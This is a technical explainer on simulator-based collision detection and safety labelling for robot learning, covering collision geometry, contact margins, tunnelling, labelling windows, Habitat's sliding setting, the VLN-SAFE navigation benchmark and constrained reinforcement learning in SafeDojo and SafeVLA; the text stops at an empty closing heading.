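# Using Simulation to Detect Collisions and Label Unsafe Robot Actions in Training Data

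## How a simulator turns contact into a safety label

In robot learning, a robot acquires its behaviour from data instead of from rules that an engineer wrote by hand. Training produces a policy, a program that turns the robot's observations (camera images, joint angles, sometimes a written instruction) into actions (joint velocities, a gripper command, a steering angle). Many policies start from demonstrations. A person guides the robot through a task, a computer records the robot's observations and actions at each moment, and training adjusts the policy until it gives similar actions in similar situations. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, a network that links images with text. The VLA takes images and an instruction such as "put the mug in the sink" and outputs robot actions. A rollout is one run of a policy, from a starting state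 to the end of the task or a time limit.

Demonstrations mostly show people doing a task well, so a policy's training data may include many good reaches but no bad ones. In *A Time-series Data Generation Tool for Risk Assessment of Robotic Applications*, Ma, Patel and colleagues (2025) explain that, for an industrial arm working beside a person, faults are rare in normal operation, and provoking them on real hardware to obtain risk labels is hard and unsafe. They instead used Gazebo, a robot simulator, to model an arm that welds or drills near two simulated hands. Their program corrupts the reading of one joint sensor in each run and labels a recorded sample as a violation whenever the tool comes within 0.2 m of the centre of a hand. Fifty welding runs with a biased sensor gave 1,402 violations in 107,138 samples, and fifty drilling runs gave 1,092 in 102,682. Random sensor noise gave none,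 because the planner typically could not find a path until the noise stopped. Even with a deliberately biased sensor, about 1% of samples were unsafe, but producing them took only computing time.

A safety label records whether an action, a step or a whole rollout was safe, as either a yes-or-no value or an amount. A simulator can supply these labels easily because it holds the position of every body at every step, but the labels can be wrong. A false collision is one that the simulator reports when the real bodies would not have touched, or when no harm would have followed. A missed collision is a harmful contact that the simulator does not report. Both are part of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens on a physical robot in a matching situation.

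### The shapes behind the picture

Simulators commonly keep two versions of each object. The virtual cameras use the drawn mesh, which may have many thousands of small triangles, while the contact test uses a much simpler set of shapes called the collision geometry. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of why simulated behaviour fails to carry over to real machines, says that simulators typically use bounding volumes, spheres and convex pieces as these simpler shapes, for speed.

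A shape is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A ball and a box are convex, but a mug is not, because a line from one side of the rim to the other crosses empty space. Contact tests for convex shapes are very fast, so simulator designers are tempted to treat everything as convex. According to the *Computation* chapter for MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used for robot learning, MuJoCo draws a non-convex mesh as the user supplied it but replaces it with its convex hull for collisions. The hull is the smallest convex shape that contains the object, roughly like tight shrink-wrap. A mug's hull fills both the opening and the space inside the handle. If a robot's finger passes through the handle, the picture shows no contact, but the simulator treats the finger as deep inside a solid body. This false collision makes the label wrong, and it also makes the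 physics wrong because the simulator pushes the finger out. ROS's *Tips for Modeling Complex Geometries*, a guide for users of the Robot Operating System, warns that a single hull keeps the robot from interacting with any meaningful feature of the object.

The usual repair is to cut the object into several nearly convex pieces and give each piece its own hull. *CuACD* (2026) describes this as a search for a sequence of flat cuts that minimizes the pieces' concavity (a measure of how far a piece departs from convex) within a budget on the number of pieces. Where the cuts fall matters a good deal for robots. *Approximate Convex Decomposition for 3D Meshes with Collision-Aware Concavity and Tree Search* (2022) introduced CoACD, a method that keeps drawer handles, kettle spouts, the inner rings of scissors and toaster slots open to contact while using fewer pieces than earlier methods. People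 also fit boxes and capsules by hand, and *VisACD* (2026) notes that the resulting shapes can differ substantially from the original mesh.

Spheres take even less computation to check. The distance between two spheres is the distance between their centres minus the two radii, so a program can cover a robot arm with a few dozen of them and check the whole arm almost instantly. However, the resulting surface is bumpy. Spheres large enough to cover a flat link bulge beyond it and cause false collisions. If the spheres are kept inside the link, they leave its corners uncovered, and the program can miss collisions there.

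Safety labels depend heavily on the simulator's default collision shapes. In Newton, a physics engine that runs on graphics processors, the function that simplifies imported meshes uses a single convex hull by default, according to the *Collisions* documentation. If a researcher imports a kitchen with this setting, the cupboards and mugs become solid, and reaching into them is labeled a collision.

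### From nearby pairs to contact forces

A scene with n shapes has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might touch, or 19,900 pairs for 200 shapes. Testing each pair exactly at every step would be far too slow, so simulators first run a coarse search called the broad phase. It encloses each shape in a box with sides parallel to the world's axes and keeps only the pairs whose boxes overlap.

Simulators also skip collision checks for some pairs by rule. According to its *Rigid collision* page, Genesis World, another robot simulator, skips pairs on the same link or on directly connected links, pairs the user has masked out, pairs in which both bodies are fixed, and pairs of bodies at rest. The first rule is sensible because neighbouring links overlap at the joint and would otherwise register as colliding all the time. But no label can recover a collision that a filter removed. If a user switches off self-collision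 for the whole robot, as Newton permits, a forearm can pass through the robot's own torso without any collision being recorded.

The remaining pairs go to the narrow phase, a test that is exact for the collision geometry but not for the drawn mesh or the real object. For two convex shapes, the standard algorithms repeatedly find the point on each shape that lies farthest in a chosen direction. They use these points to calculate either how far apart the shapes are or how deeply they overlap. The result includes the contact points, the direction in which the surfaces face each other, and a signed distance, which is positive for a gap, zero for touching, and negative for penetration.

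Simulators often list a contact before the surfaces meet, so that the physics can respond in time. This is a trap for anyone who writes labels. In MuJoCo a contact becomes active when the distance falls below a margin that the user sets or, with an optional feature, when the simulator predicts contact within the next time step. Newton uses two settings. Write s for the true distance between two surfaces, m for the sum of their margins and g for the sum of their gaps. The engine generates a contact when

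s ≤ m + g.

By default each shape has a margin of zero and a gap of 0.1 m, so the list can include pairs of surfaces that are still 20 cm apart. If a collision rule, the exact test that decides whether a step counts as a collision, only checked whether the list had an entry, it would flag a hand hovering 15 cm above a table. A rule that requires s < 0 can instead miss real contact. With a margin of 1 mm on each shape, the physics keeps resting surfaces 2 mm apart, so the distance may never become negative, even while one body presses hard on the other.

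After detection comes the solver, which computes the forces. MuJoCo writes the motion of all the bodies as

M·(dv/dt) + c = τ + Jᵀf,

where M is the inertia, v the velocities, c the effect of gravity and of the motion itself, τ the motor and other applied forces, f the forces at contacts and other constraints, and Jᵀ the matrix that converts those forces into forces at the joints. Everything except dv/dt and f is known at the start of the step, and the solver looks for an f that resists further penetration. MuJoCo treats contacts as soft: bodies sink into each other slightly, and stiffness and damping settings govern how firmly the solver pushes them apart.

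A rule that uses contact force can distinguish a light touch from a hard impact, which a rule based on distance alone cannot do. Genesis World gives the force in newtons at each contact and the total for each link of the robot. The total is convenient, but two equal pushes from opposite sides cancel out, so a link jammed between two shelves may look untouched. Aljalbout and colleagues also note that simulators rely on simplified contact models, such as contact at single points or springs with dampers, which often miss important physical behaviour. A force label deserves less trust than an overlap label for the same scene because it depends not only on shapes and positions, as an overlap label does, but also on material settings that few people have measured.

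### Contacts between checks

All these tests check for contact only at separate instants, so they can miss a collision that happens between checks. Suppose a tool 1 cm long in its direction of travel moves at 1 m/s toward a panel 2 cm thick, and the simulator checks for contact 20 times a second. The tool overlaps the panel while its front edge travels 3 cm, the panel's thickness plus the tool's length. That takes 30 milliseconds, but the checks are 50 milliseconds apart. If their timing is random, on average a check falls within the overlap on three passes out of five. On the other two, the tool is in front of the panel at one check and behind it at the next, so the simulator finds no contact. To guarantee a check during the overlap, the simulator would have to check about 34 times a second, or the tool would have to move no faster than 0.6 m/s.

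Engineers call this tunnelling. The documentation for DigitalRune, a physics engine for games, gives the example of a bullet that is in front of a wall in one frame and behind it in the next. One remedy is continuous collision detection, which also checks the path between frames. In the game engine Unity, one form of it sweeps a body along its current velocity, computes the time of impact and moves the body only to that point. This takes extra processor time and, according to DigitalRune's documentation, continuous collision detection can still miss some collisions caused by rotation. This limitation is a particular problem for robot arms because most of their links move by rotating.

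Physics steps are usually much finer than 20 a second. Newton's introductory example checks for collisions 600 times a second, so a tool at 1 m/s moves less than 2 mm between checks. For scenes that need a lot of computation, the same documentation suggests checking once per frame, and at 60 frames a second the tool moves 1.7 cm between checks. Labels tend to be written at a coarser rate. A policy may issue 20 actions a second, and a labelling program that reads the contact list only at those moments will miss a 10-millisecond blow that falls between them, even though the physics engine detected it and the tool bounced off. The program has to track a value across all the physics steps, such as the largest force or the smallest distance since the last action.

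### From contact to label

Most contacts a robot makes are harmless. When a mobile robot fetches a mug, its wheels are always touching the floor, and its fingers touch the mug for half the task. The collision rule must exclude these contacts. An engineer can list the forbidden pairs of objects and permit the rest, but any pair left off the list by mistake becomes a missed collision. If the engineer lists the permitted pairs instead, an omission produces a false collision. The permitted pairs also change during a task. Once the fingers have closed, the mug is in effect part of the robot, so contact between the mug and the fingers is now permitted, but contact between the mug and the shelf is a collision until it is time to set the mug down there.

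Excluding a pair of bodies from the label does not affect the simulated motion, but disabling collisions between them in the physics engine lets them pass through each other. Once they do, the rest of the rollout is no longer physically valid.

What remains is a list of steps at which a forbidden contact occurred. Training data consist of actions, however, and the action that coincides with the impact is often not the one that caused it. A simple way to assign blame is a window of H steps. Let c(k) be 1 if a forbidden contact occurs while the robot carries out action k, and 0 otherwise. The action at step t is unsafe if a forbidden contact occurs within the next H steps, counting step t itself:

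y(t) = 1 if c(k) = 1 for at least one k from t to t + H − 1; otherwise y(t) = 0.

In a hypothetical ten-step trajectory, a robot arm carries a mug past a glass. Actions 1 to 3 lift the mug, action 4 turns it toward the glass, and actions 5 to 7 speed it up. The mug strikes the glass during action 8, and actions 9 and 10 pull the arm back.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
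| Forbidden contact, c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe action, H = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe action, H = 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With H = 1, only action 8 is labeled unsafe, and by then it was probably too late to avoid the collision. If the arm moves at 1 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², it needs 0.2 seconds to stop, or four steps at 20 steps a second. A policy that learned to avoid only action 8 would still hit the glass. With H = 5, the window reaches back to the turn in action 4, where a different choice would have helped. H = 8 is too long because it labels every action up to the impact unsafe, including a harmless lift.

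The window labels actions by their timing, and an unsafe label doesn't show that the action caused the collision. If the arm had turned at step 4 and braked at step 5, the same action 4 would have been labeled safe, so its label depends partly on what the policy did afterwards. In one welding run by Ma and colleagues, the program biased a joint sensor, the joint began to accelerate several time stamps later, and then the collision occurred. A short window would mark the collision but label the moment of the fault safe. The researchers recorded the fault and the violation separately, which was possible only because they injected the fault themselves.

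The labels have two smaller problems. If the mug were still touching the glass at step 9, both settings of H would mark the withdrawal as unsafe, even though the arm should draw back. Counting only the first step of each contact avoids this. For actions 9 and 10, the window with H = 5 runs past the end of the recording, so their zeros show only that no contact occurred in the recorded steps, not that the actions were safe.

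### What the label is for

The simplest use of these labels is to discard data. A researcher can delete every rollout that contains a violation or cut out only the unsafe actions. In the example above, deleting the rollout removes ten actions, while cutting out only the unsafe ones removes five when H = 5. Deleting the whole rollout also discards the withdrawal at the end, which may be the only example in the data of recovering from a collision.

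In reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error, the label can become a cost, a number that penalises unsafe behaviour and is kept separate from the task reward. Training then increases the expected reward while keeping the expected total cost under a limit. This doesn't require a long labelling window. A cost of 1 at the moment of contact is enough, because the algorithm estimates future cost from each state and so attributes the cost to earlier actions. The cost can also grow with force, or with an estimate of damage such as the scores in OopsieVerse, rather than being only 0 or 1.

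A third possibility is to train a predictor, a model that estimates from camera images whether the robot is about to hit something. A predictor is needed because, as Aljalbout and colleagues describe, exact collisions are privileged data, available in the simulator but not in the real world. Its warning can stop a robot before contact even though the robot has no access to the true state. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), a study of robots that navigate by spoken-style instructions, also relies on predicting collisions, but uses a guard that needs no training. When the guard predicts a collision, it blocks forward steps, carries out an escape move and returns control to the unchanged policy.

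General-purpose models do not yet supply such warnings dependably. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tested three vision-language models on simulated scenes. One task was to classify the current state as safely apart, in collision, or about to collide, and the other was to warn before contact. The best score on either task was 56% on Macro-F1, a measure that balances false alarms against misses and gives every class equal weight. Distinguishing "in collision" from "about to collide" in these images corresponds to the difference between H = 1 and a longer window.

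Finally, the label can serve as a pass-or-fail criterion in evaluation. Suppose a policy completes 80 of 100 rollouts, and 30 of the 100 contain a violation, including 20 of the completed ones. Its success rate is 80%, its violation rate is 30%, and its safe success rate, the share of rollouts completed without a violation, is 60%. The safe success and violation rates add up to 90% because the other ten rollouts failed without a violation.

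A simulator can label images using only the distance to an object. *Training Your NVIDIA JetBot to Avoid Collisions Using NVIDIA Isaac Sim*, an early NVIDIA tutorial for the 2020.2 version of the simulator, shows how to train a simple classifier that sorts images from a small wheeled robot's single camera into "blocked" and "free". The user places the robot in a simulated room with a banana in front of it. The simulator moves the banana at random between 10 and 40 cm ahead and up to 10 cm to either side, while a recorder saves the camera's images. These all go into the collision folder. The user then changes the range so that nothing stands within 40 cm, and the new images go into the other folder. Varying the lighting and the size and colour of objects, a technique known as domain randomisation, is meant to help the trained classifier cope with a real room. The tutorial also accounts for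 the real camera's pinkish tinge.

The label depends on where the user put the banana, not on a contact test. Hulls, margins and missed checks therefore cannot corrupt it, but it also doesn't reflect what the robot was doing. An image with a banana 35 cm ahead is labeled "blocked" whether the robot is driving toward the banana or standing still. The tutorial ends once the two folders are full and leaves the training and the trial on a real JetBot to the reader, so it gives no figure for how well the classifier works outside the simulator.

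## Indoor navigation: how the collision rule changes the result

Habitat, a simulator used in much of the research on indoor navigation, also reports collisions without testing whether two solid bodies touch. It loads 3D scans of real buildings, each with a navigation mesh that maps the floor area where the centre of the robot's body can stand. Habitat treats the body as an upright cylinder, so the mesh stops about one cylinder radius from walls and furniture. When a policy commands a step that would end outside the mesh, Habitat shortens the step and records a collision without simulating an impact.

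*Successful but Unsafe*, published in October 2026, uses this signal to build VLN-SAFE, a benchmark that measures how often agents touch things while following directions such as "leave the bedroom and wait by the sofa". An agent is a policy plus any planner or controller that carries out its decisions. In the oldest form of this task, agents jumped between fixed viewpoints, so contact could not happen. In the newer, continuous form, they move forward in short steps and can hit furniture, but researchers still mostly score whether the agent stopped near the goal and how well it kept to the route.

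### A shortened step

Let p be the agent's position before a forward step, p* the position the policy commanded, and p′ the position where Habitat actually puts the agent after checking the mesh. The collision rule is

κ = 1 if ‖p′ − p‖² + 10⁻⁵ < ‖p* − p‖²; otherwise κ = 0.

A step counts as a collision if the agent travelled a shorter distance than the policy commanded, apart from a tiny tolerance for rounding. The rule compares distances and ignores whether the agent reached the commanded point. According to a comment in Gemfury's *object controls*, a hosted copy of the relevant source file, this is because Habitat moves the end point of a step on stairs even though the agent has hit nothing. The simulator returns the result after every action, according to AI Habitat's *habitat_sim.agent.ObjectControls* page, so a researcher gets a safety label for each step without extra work.

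The tolerance is very small. Habitat sets the flag once it has removed about 0.02 mm from a 25 cm step. An agent that already touches a long straight wall and moves into it at just one degree loses about 0.04 mm of its step, which is enough to set the flag. The flag is therefore the same for a graze that nobody would notice and a head-on crash.

The collision label also doesn't record force, speed, damage or what the agent hit. The mesh shows the building as it was when scanned, so VLN-SAFE has no moving people and no objects added later. In some places the mesh ends where the scan shows no surface, and a step across that edge looks like a false collision. The simulator can also miss collisions if the cylinder representing the robot's body is too small. On R2R-CE, the main set of routes in VLN-SAFE, the cylinder has a radius of only 10 cm. A path that keeps the robot's centre 12 cm from a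 wall therefore counts as collision-free, but a LoCoBot, a small research robot with a radius of 17.5 cm, would hit the wall.

### Sliding along the wall

The "allow_sliding" setting, listed on AI Habitat's *SimulatorConfiguration* page, determines what happens to the rest of a shortened step. With sliding on, Habitat moves the agent to a point on the mesh near its target, so the agent slides along the wall and keeps most of its progress. With sliding off, which VLN-SAFE calls blocking, Habitat rejects the step and the agent stays at or near its starting point. The setting doesn't affect turns.

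Researchers have known for years that this setting matters. For *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues scanned a 6.5 by 10 m laboratory room, loaded the scan into Habitat, and ran nine navigation models both in the simulated room and on a real LoCoBot. The robot had to reach a point given as a distance and direction. Each model attempted five routes three times in each of three layouts of cardboard obstacles, for a total of 405 simulated and 405 real runs. The real runs took about 40 hours.

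Each of the nine models had one score in simulation and one in reality. A correlation near 1 between the two sets of scores means that models that do better in simulation also do better on the robot. With Habitat set up as in a public competition that year, the correlation for success rate was 0.18, so the simulated results were almost useless for choosing a model. The correlation was 0.603 for SPL, a score that gives a successful run more credit the closer its route is to the shortest one.

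Kadian and colleagues traced much of the problem to sliding. Their agents had learned to push into a corner and let the simulator carry them around it. Habitat measured each such step as a straight line, which cut through the wall, so some routes scored as shorter than the shortest possible one. On the real LoCoBot, bump sensors stop the robot at the first touch. The researchers then tested sliding on and off with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. Sliding off with no movement error gave the best match, at 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL. The competition settings also had no movement error, so turning sliding off accounted for the whole improvement.

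These correlations call for some caution because they rest on nine models in one room, and the researchers chose the best setting using the same real runs they then used to report the match. The original 0.18 is also partly a ceiling effect, because with sliding on, nearly every model succeeded almost every time in simulation, which left little variation to correlate. The evidence against training with sliding is much weaker than the evidence against testing with it. The paper describes policies that exploit sliding as failing disastrously in the real world, but the three models trained with sliding reached SPL scores of 0.58 to 0.64 on the robot, around the middle of the group. Among the models that used only colour images, the one trained with sliding scored 0.61 and the two trained without it scored 0.33 and 0.44, although those two had also trained with movement error.

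Habitat still allows sliding by default. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025) found that most of the published navigation code it examined turns sliding off. For agents that follow directions, the rule depends on the set of routes. *ETPNav* (2023), which introduced one of the agents in VLN-SAFE, lists sliding as allowed on R2R-CE and forbidden on RxR-CE, which has longer routes and uses a wider robot body. *Successful but Unsafe* surveyed papers that report standard results on the task and found only three that state whether sliding was allowed.

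VLN-SAFE runs the same agents on the same routes under both settings. The six agents are Seq2Seq and CMA, two recurrent networks from 2020; StreamVLN and OmniNav, two VLAs; and ETPNav and ETP-R1, which build a map of places and plan across it. None received further training. Each attempted 1,839 rollouts in buildings absent from the training data. A rollout succeeds if the agent chooses to stop within 3 m of the goal, measured along the floor, and fails if the agent has not stopped after 500 actions. The safe success rates below are the success rate multiplied by the share of successes without contact. All values are percentages.

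| Agent | Success, sliding | Success, blocking | Successes with contact, sliding | Successes with contact, blocking | Safe success, sliding | Safe success, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5 | 31.4 | 56.8 | 48.4 | 29.2 | 16.2 |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6 | 50.5 | 41.7 | 42.3 | 37.7 | 29.1 |
| ETPNav | 56.9 | 41.5 | 40.2 | 31.8 | 34.0 | 28.3 |
| StreamVLN | 56.0 | 27.7 | 38.5 | 17.6 | 34.4 | 22.8 |
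| CMA | 30.2 | 12.1 | 40.9 | 23.3 | 17.8 | 9.3 |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1 | 10.4 | 41.5 | 20.9 | 12.9 | 8.2 |

With sliding on, 38.5 to 56.8% of successful episodes include at least one collision. OmniNav has the highest success rate but ranks fourth on safe success. The median first collision comes 32 to 46% of the way through the episode, so contact often begins well before arrival. When ETP-R1 succeeds with contact, it collides on five steps on average.

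Blocking lowers success by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. Seq2Seq has the smallest drop in points because it had few successes under sliding, but it loses more than half of them, while ETP-R1 loses about a fifth. The share of successes with contact also falls for five of the six agents. This isn't an improvement, because 44 to 91% of the successes that involved contact under sliding, depending on the agent, become failures under blocking and are no longer counted. Among contact-free successes, 11 to 42% also become failures, which is odd because the setting should have made no difference if Habitat never shortened a step. Some of this turnover is probably ordinary variation between runs.

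The size of the drop also depends on how the agents were trained. ETPNav, for instance, was trained on R2R-CE with sliding allowed, so blocked steps are new to it. Monaci and colleagues measured this effect in agents that look for the place shown in a photograph. One such agent, DEBiT, uses a vision network pretrained to compare two viewpoints. It succeeded in 90.5% of episodes when trained and tested with sliding, 81.7% when trained and tested with blocking, and 59.5% when trained with sliding but tested with blocking.

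A smaller network without that head start behaved differently. It reached 83.6% when trained and tested with sliding, but 31.7% when trained and tested with blocking. Training with sliding and testing with blocking gave 54.6%, and further training with blocking raised this to 65.7%. Monaci and colleagues suspect that an untrained network gets stuck so often under blocking that the goal rarely comes into view, which leaves little chance to learn what it looks like. Researchers who want a policy that can handle real walls may therefore do well to start training with sliding and switch to blocking later.

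VLN-SAFE's blocking results are also affected by the removal of Tryout, ETPNav's routine for getting unstuck. If a forward step leaves the agent's position unchanged, Tryout turns it to each of seven headings in turn, from 90 degrees left to 90 degrees right, and tries a step until one works. On RxR-CE, where agents may not slide, *ETPNav* reports 54.79% success with the routine and 22.61% without it. VLN-SAFE disables the routine in all its runs and reports 23.4% on a subset of the same routes. That figure fairly describes a policy with no way to free itself, but not ETPNav as released. VLN-SAFE's RxR-CE results with sliding on, where 79.1% of ETP-R1's successes involve contact, also come from a nonstandard setting, since the usual rules for those routes forbid sliding.

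### When the robot "barely moved"

Some navigation software does not pass on Habitat's collision flag, so programmers often count a forward command as a collision if the agent barely moved. VLN-SAFE reproduces this substitute test with a threshold of 0.1 mm. With sliding on, the test finds no collision in 77.7 to 87.6% of the episodes where Habitat flagged one. Habitat's flag marks a collision in 41.7% of ETP-R1's successful episodes, while the substitute detects one in 6.4%.

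Geometry explains most of the gap. An agent that is touching a straight wall and steps into it at an angle θ slides about 25·cos θ cm. At 30 degrees, it travels almost 22 cm. To move less than 0.1 mm, it would have to be within about 0.02 degrees of head-on or get wedged in a corner. The substitute detects a stuck robot well, which is what Tryout uses it for, but it detects contact very poorly while sliding is on.

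VLN-SAFE does not train a policy on these labels, but its results allow a rough estimate of how many would be wrong. Suppose ETP-R1's successful episodes were used as demonstrations after removing those with a detected collision. Of the 1,839 episodes, about 1,188 succeed, and about 495 of those contain contact. The substitute detects only about 76 of the 495. The other 1,112 successful episodes would enter the training set as safe examples, although roughly 419 of them, or 38%, contain contact. Collecting more episodes would not help, because the substitute consistently misses the same kind of event, and a policy trained on the data would learn that brushing along walls is normal.

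A collision predictor would have a different problem. *Collision Replay* (Raistrick, Kulkarni and Fouhey, 2021) used Habitat's yes-or-no collision signal to teach a network how far away obstacles are. A simulated agent wandered at random through scanned buildings, taking ten walks of 500 steps in each. Whenever it bumped into something, that step was labelled 0, the step before it 1, and so on, and the network was trained to predict these numbers from images. Because a wandering agent often takes a roundabout path to a nearby wall, the network outputs a probability for each number of steps, up to "ten or more".

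Suppose such an agent approaches a wall at a shallow angle, touches it on step 4, scrapes along it, and stops in a corner on step 10. The engine's flag puts step 3 one step from a collision. The substitute puts it seven steps away, so an image of a wall 25 cm ahead is labeled as having 1.75 m of free travel. With a window of H = 3 actions, the engine's flag marks steps 2 to 10 as unsafe, while the substitute marks only steps 8 to 10. Raistrick and colleagues designed their method to tolerate labels that are sometimes too high, as long as the network also sees enough low ones. With sliding on, the substitute would remove most of the low labels, and the network would learn the locations of corners instead of walls.

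Blocking makes the two rules agree more closely, but it also produces many nearly identical collision steps, because a stuck agent keeps pressing against the same obstacle. Under blocking, CMA averages about 300 collision steps per episode but fewer than four separate collision events, or roughly 80 steps per event. Unless the researcher keeps only the start of each event, repeated steps from a few walls will dominate the training set.

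### Warning of a collision three steps ahead

VLN-SAFE also tests which signals could warn an agent of a collision. At each decision, the researchers recorded whether a flagged collision followed within the next three actions, with blocking on. They measured how well each signal predicted this using AUROC, the probability that the signal is higher at a randomly chosen decision followed by such a collision than at a randomly chosen decision that wasn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

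The depth signal was the room the next forward step would leave, calculated from distances measured by cameras facing in all directions. On R2R-CE, it scored between 0.759 and 0.832. Movement history did better, at 0.862 to 0.981. It flags a forward step when the agent is back within 1 cm of a place where an earlier forward step did not move it, and is facing nearly the same way as before. For ETP-R1, all 28,428 forward steps flagged by movement history collided.

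Repeated collisions inflate that record. An agent that has just failed to walk through a wall will fail again from the same spot, and such repeats make up a large part of all collisions under blocking. History cannot be used to predict the first contact at a new place. Depth still scored 0.714 to 0.851 at places where the agent had not yet stalled.

The policies' own scores were a poor guide to danger. The researchers tested three measures: how evenly a policy spread its preferences over its options, the gap between its top two options, and how likely it was to stop. These measures scored from 0.301 to 0.673. One that scores well below 0.5 could be reversed to make it useful, but the direction differed from agent to agent. Switching to the policy's next choice whenever its top choice looks dangerous would also help little, because in only 0.4 to 4.0% of risky decisions on R2R-CE was there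 a safe alternative that the policy rated nearly as highly. The researchers did not examine the networks' internal layers, which may still represent the danger.

The run-time guard in VLN-SAFE therefore relies on depth and history. It blocks a forward step that would leave less than 5 cm of clearance or that repeats an earlier failure. To escape, it turns the agent toward the nearest open heading and moves it one step forward. To avoid trapping the agent, the guard allows steps with too little clearance after three depth-based blocks in a row or twelve in an episode.

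On R2R-CE with blocking, the guard removed 62 to 98% of collision steps across five agents and raised success by 6.9 to 29.3 points. Most of the added successes came in episodes where the unguarded agent had got stuck. On RxR-CE, the guard raised ETPNav's success from 23.4 to 49.7%, but that baseline excludes Tryout, which already served the same purpose. The results with sliding on are better evidence about safety, because the guard rarely needs to free a stuck agent. Success stayed about the same for all four agents tested, while safe success rose by 4.1 to 12.4 points.

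An experiment with ETP-R1 under blocking tested the two signals separately. History alone raised success from 50.5% to 57.6% but left safe success at 29.1%. With depth alone, safe success rose to 39.2%, though success reached only 52.9%. Replacing both signals with the navigation mesh, which shows exactly which steps Habitat would shorten, raised safe success to 61.3%. Most of the remaining contact thus comes from obstacles or mesh edges that the guard failed to detect, not from a lack of ways around them.

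Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-VLN*, had earlier reduced collisions on the same routes by retraining. They sorted collisions by cause: a waypoint inside an obstacle, such as a wardrobe; an obstacle on the way to a reachable waypoint; and a path that becomes blocked while the robot is moving. Their version of ETPNav cut the reported rate of collisions on the way to a waypoint from 14.0 to 4.3, but its success rate rose only from 57.1 to 57.9%. R2R-CE has no moving objects, so they imitated moving obstacles by randomly making the chosen waypoint unreachable, and the original ETPNav's success rate fell to 54.1%. This tests whether an agent can change its plan, but not whether it would avoid a person.

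Nobody has yet reported a trial of the VLN-SAFE guard on a physical robot, and its history signal looks especially hard to transfer. It requires recognising a position to within 1 cm, which is easy when the simulator supplies exact coordinates. On their real LoCoBot, Kadian and colleagues measured average position errors of about 7 cm with a laser scanner and 40 cm with wheel and motion sensors. A robot pushing against a wall may also spin its wheels, so its wheel sensors would register movement while it is stuck.

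## Collision costs in reinforcement learning: SafeVLA and SafeDojo

The VLN-SAFE guard overrides a policy's unsafe steps without changing the policy. Reinforcement learning turns the same kind of label into a cost and uses it to update the policy.

One way to combine this cost with the task reward is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every violation, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. A robot may still gain by pushing past a vase to reach its goal sooner if the penalty is small, and it may learn to stand still if the penalty is large. In constrained reinforcement learning, the engineer instead sets a limit on average cost, called the budget, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty during training to meet it.

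### From a budget to a penalty

Let r(t) be the task reward at step t and c(t) the cost. The constrained problem is

maximise E[Σ γᵗ·r(t)] while keeping E[Σ γᵗ·c(t)] ≤ d,

where E is the average over the policy's rollouts, d is the budget, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The standard method combines the two parts into one expression,

E[Σ γᵗ·r(t)] − λ·(E[Σ γᵗ·c(t)] − d),

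in which λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the penalty per unit of cost. Training alternates between two steps. It changes the policy to increase this expression at the current λ, then changes λ according to whether the policy kept to the budget.

*SafeDojo* (2026), which trains a robot arm to work around obstacles, uses the update

new λ = max(0, λ + α·(c̄ − d)),

where c̄ is the mean cost of the latest group of rollouts, the budget d is 0.2 and the rate α is 0.05. Suppose λ starts at 0.2. If the mean cost is 0.5, the policy is 0.3 over budget, so λ rises by 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, to 0.215. If the next group has a mean cost of 0.1, the policy is 0.1 under budget and λ falls by 0.005, to 0.210. The multiplier never drops below zero, because a negative penalty would reward collisions. Had it stood at 0.003, the second update would have set it to 0, not −0.002.

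### The events that cost SafeVLA

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a VLA for household robots. They started from SPOC, a policy that learned by imitating experts in simulated houses. SPOC controls a one-armed wheeled robot using two cameras and 20 actions, such as driving 20 cm or turning 30 degrees. The robot has to find an object (ObjNav), pick up one that is in view (PickUp), or do both in turn (Fetch). Five rules determine the cost.

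| Rule | When the simulator charges a cost of 1 |
|---|---|
| Corner | The robot collides at a place where it can reach few of the surrounding points on the map |
| Blind spot | The robot hits an object that its cameras showed recently but do not show now |
| Fragile collection | The robot touches an object in a tight cluster of movable objects, and that object's state changes |
| Critical point | An object that was already unstable changes state, for example by falling |
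| Dangerous equipment | The robot touches an item on a list of hazards, such as a gas canister or a handsaw, and the item's state changes |

The critical-point rule depends on a test that only a simulator can perform, because in a real kitchen it would knock the knife off the counter. The program gives every object a tiny push of about 0.2 newtons in a random direction, runs the physics for some frames, records which objects moved beyond a threshold, and then puts everything back.

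Read literally, these rules would miss some ordinary collisions. If the robot drives into a table that is in full view on an open floor and nothing on the table moves, none of the five seems to apply. To check for gaps, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model, to propose further rules from logs of unsafe behaviour. The original rules had already flagged every wall collision and 99% of the incidents at doors. None of the new rules dealt specifically with furniture on open floor, so this gap may remain.

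In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues defined cost differently. They assigned a cost of 1 when an object moved or rotated too far in a single step, 2 when several did, and a separate cost of 1 when the robot hit something that could damage it. Both versions report the same main results, so it is unclear which definition produced them.

The choice of training scenes also matters, because a policy cannot learn from a cost it never incurs. The researchers drew on 150,000 computer-generated houses and a library of 800,000 3D objects, and used scenes with narrow corners, crowded surfaces, precariously placed objects and hazardous equipment. When they trained the policy in one-room scenes without these features, its average cost on ObjNav was 5.01 instead of 1.85, and its success rate was 64.5% instead of 86.5%. However, the one-room scenes also gave the policy no practice at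 moving between rooms, which alone could cause more collisions.

### What the budget achieved

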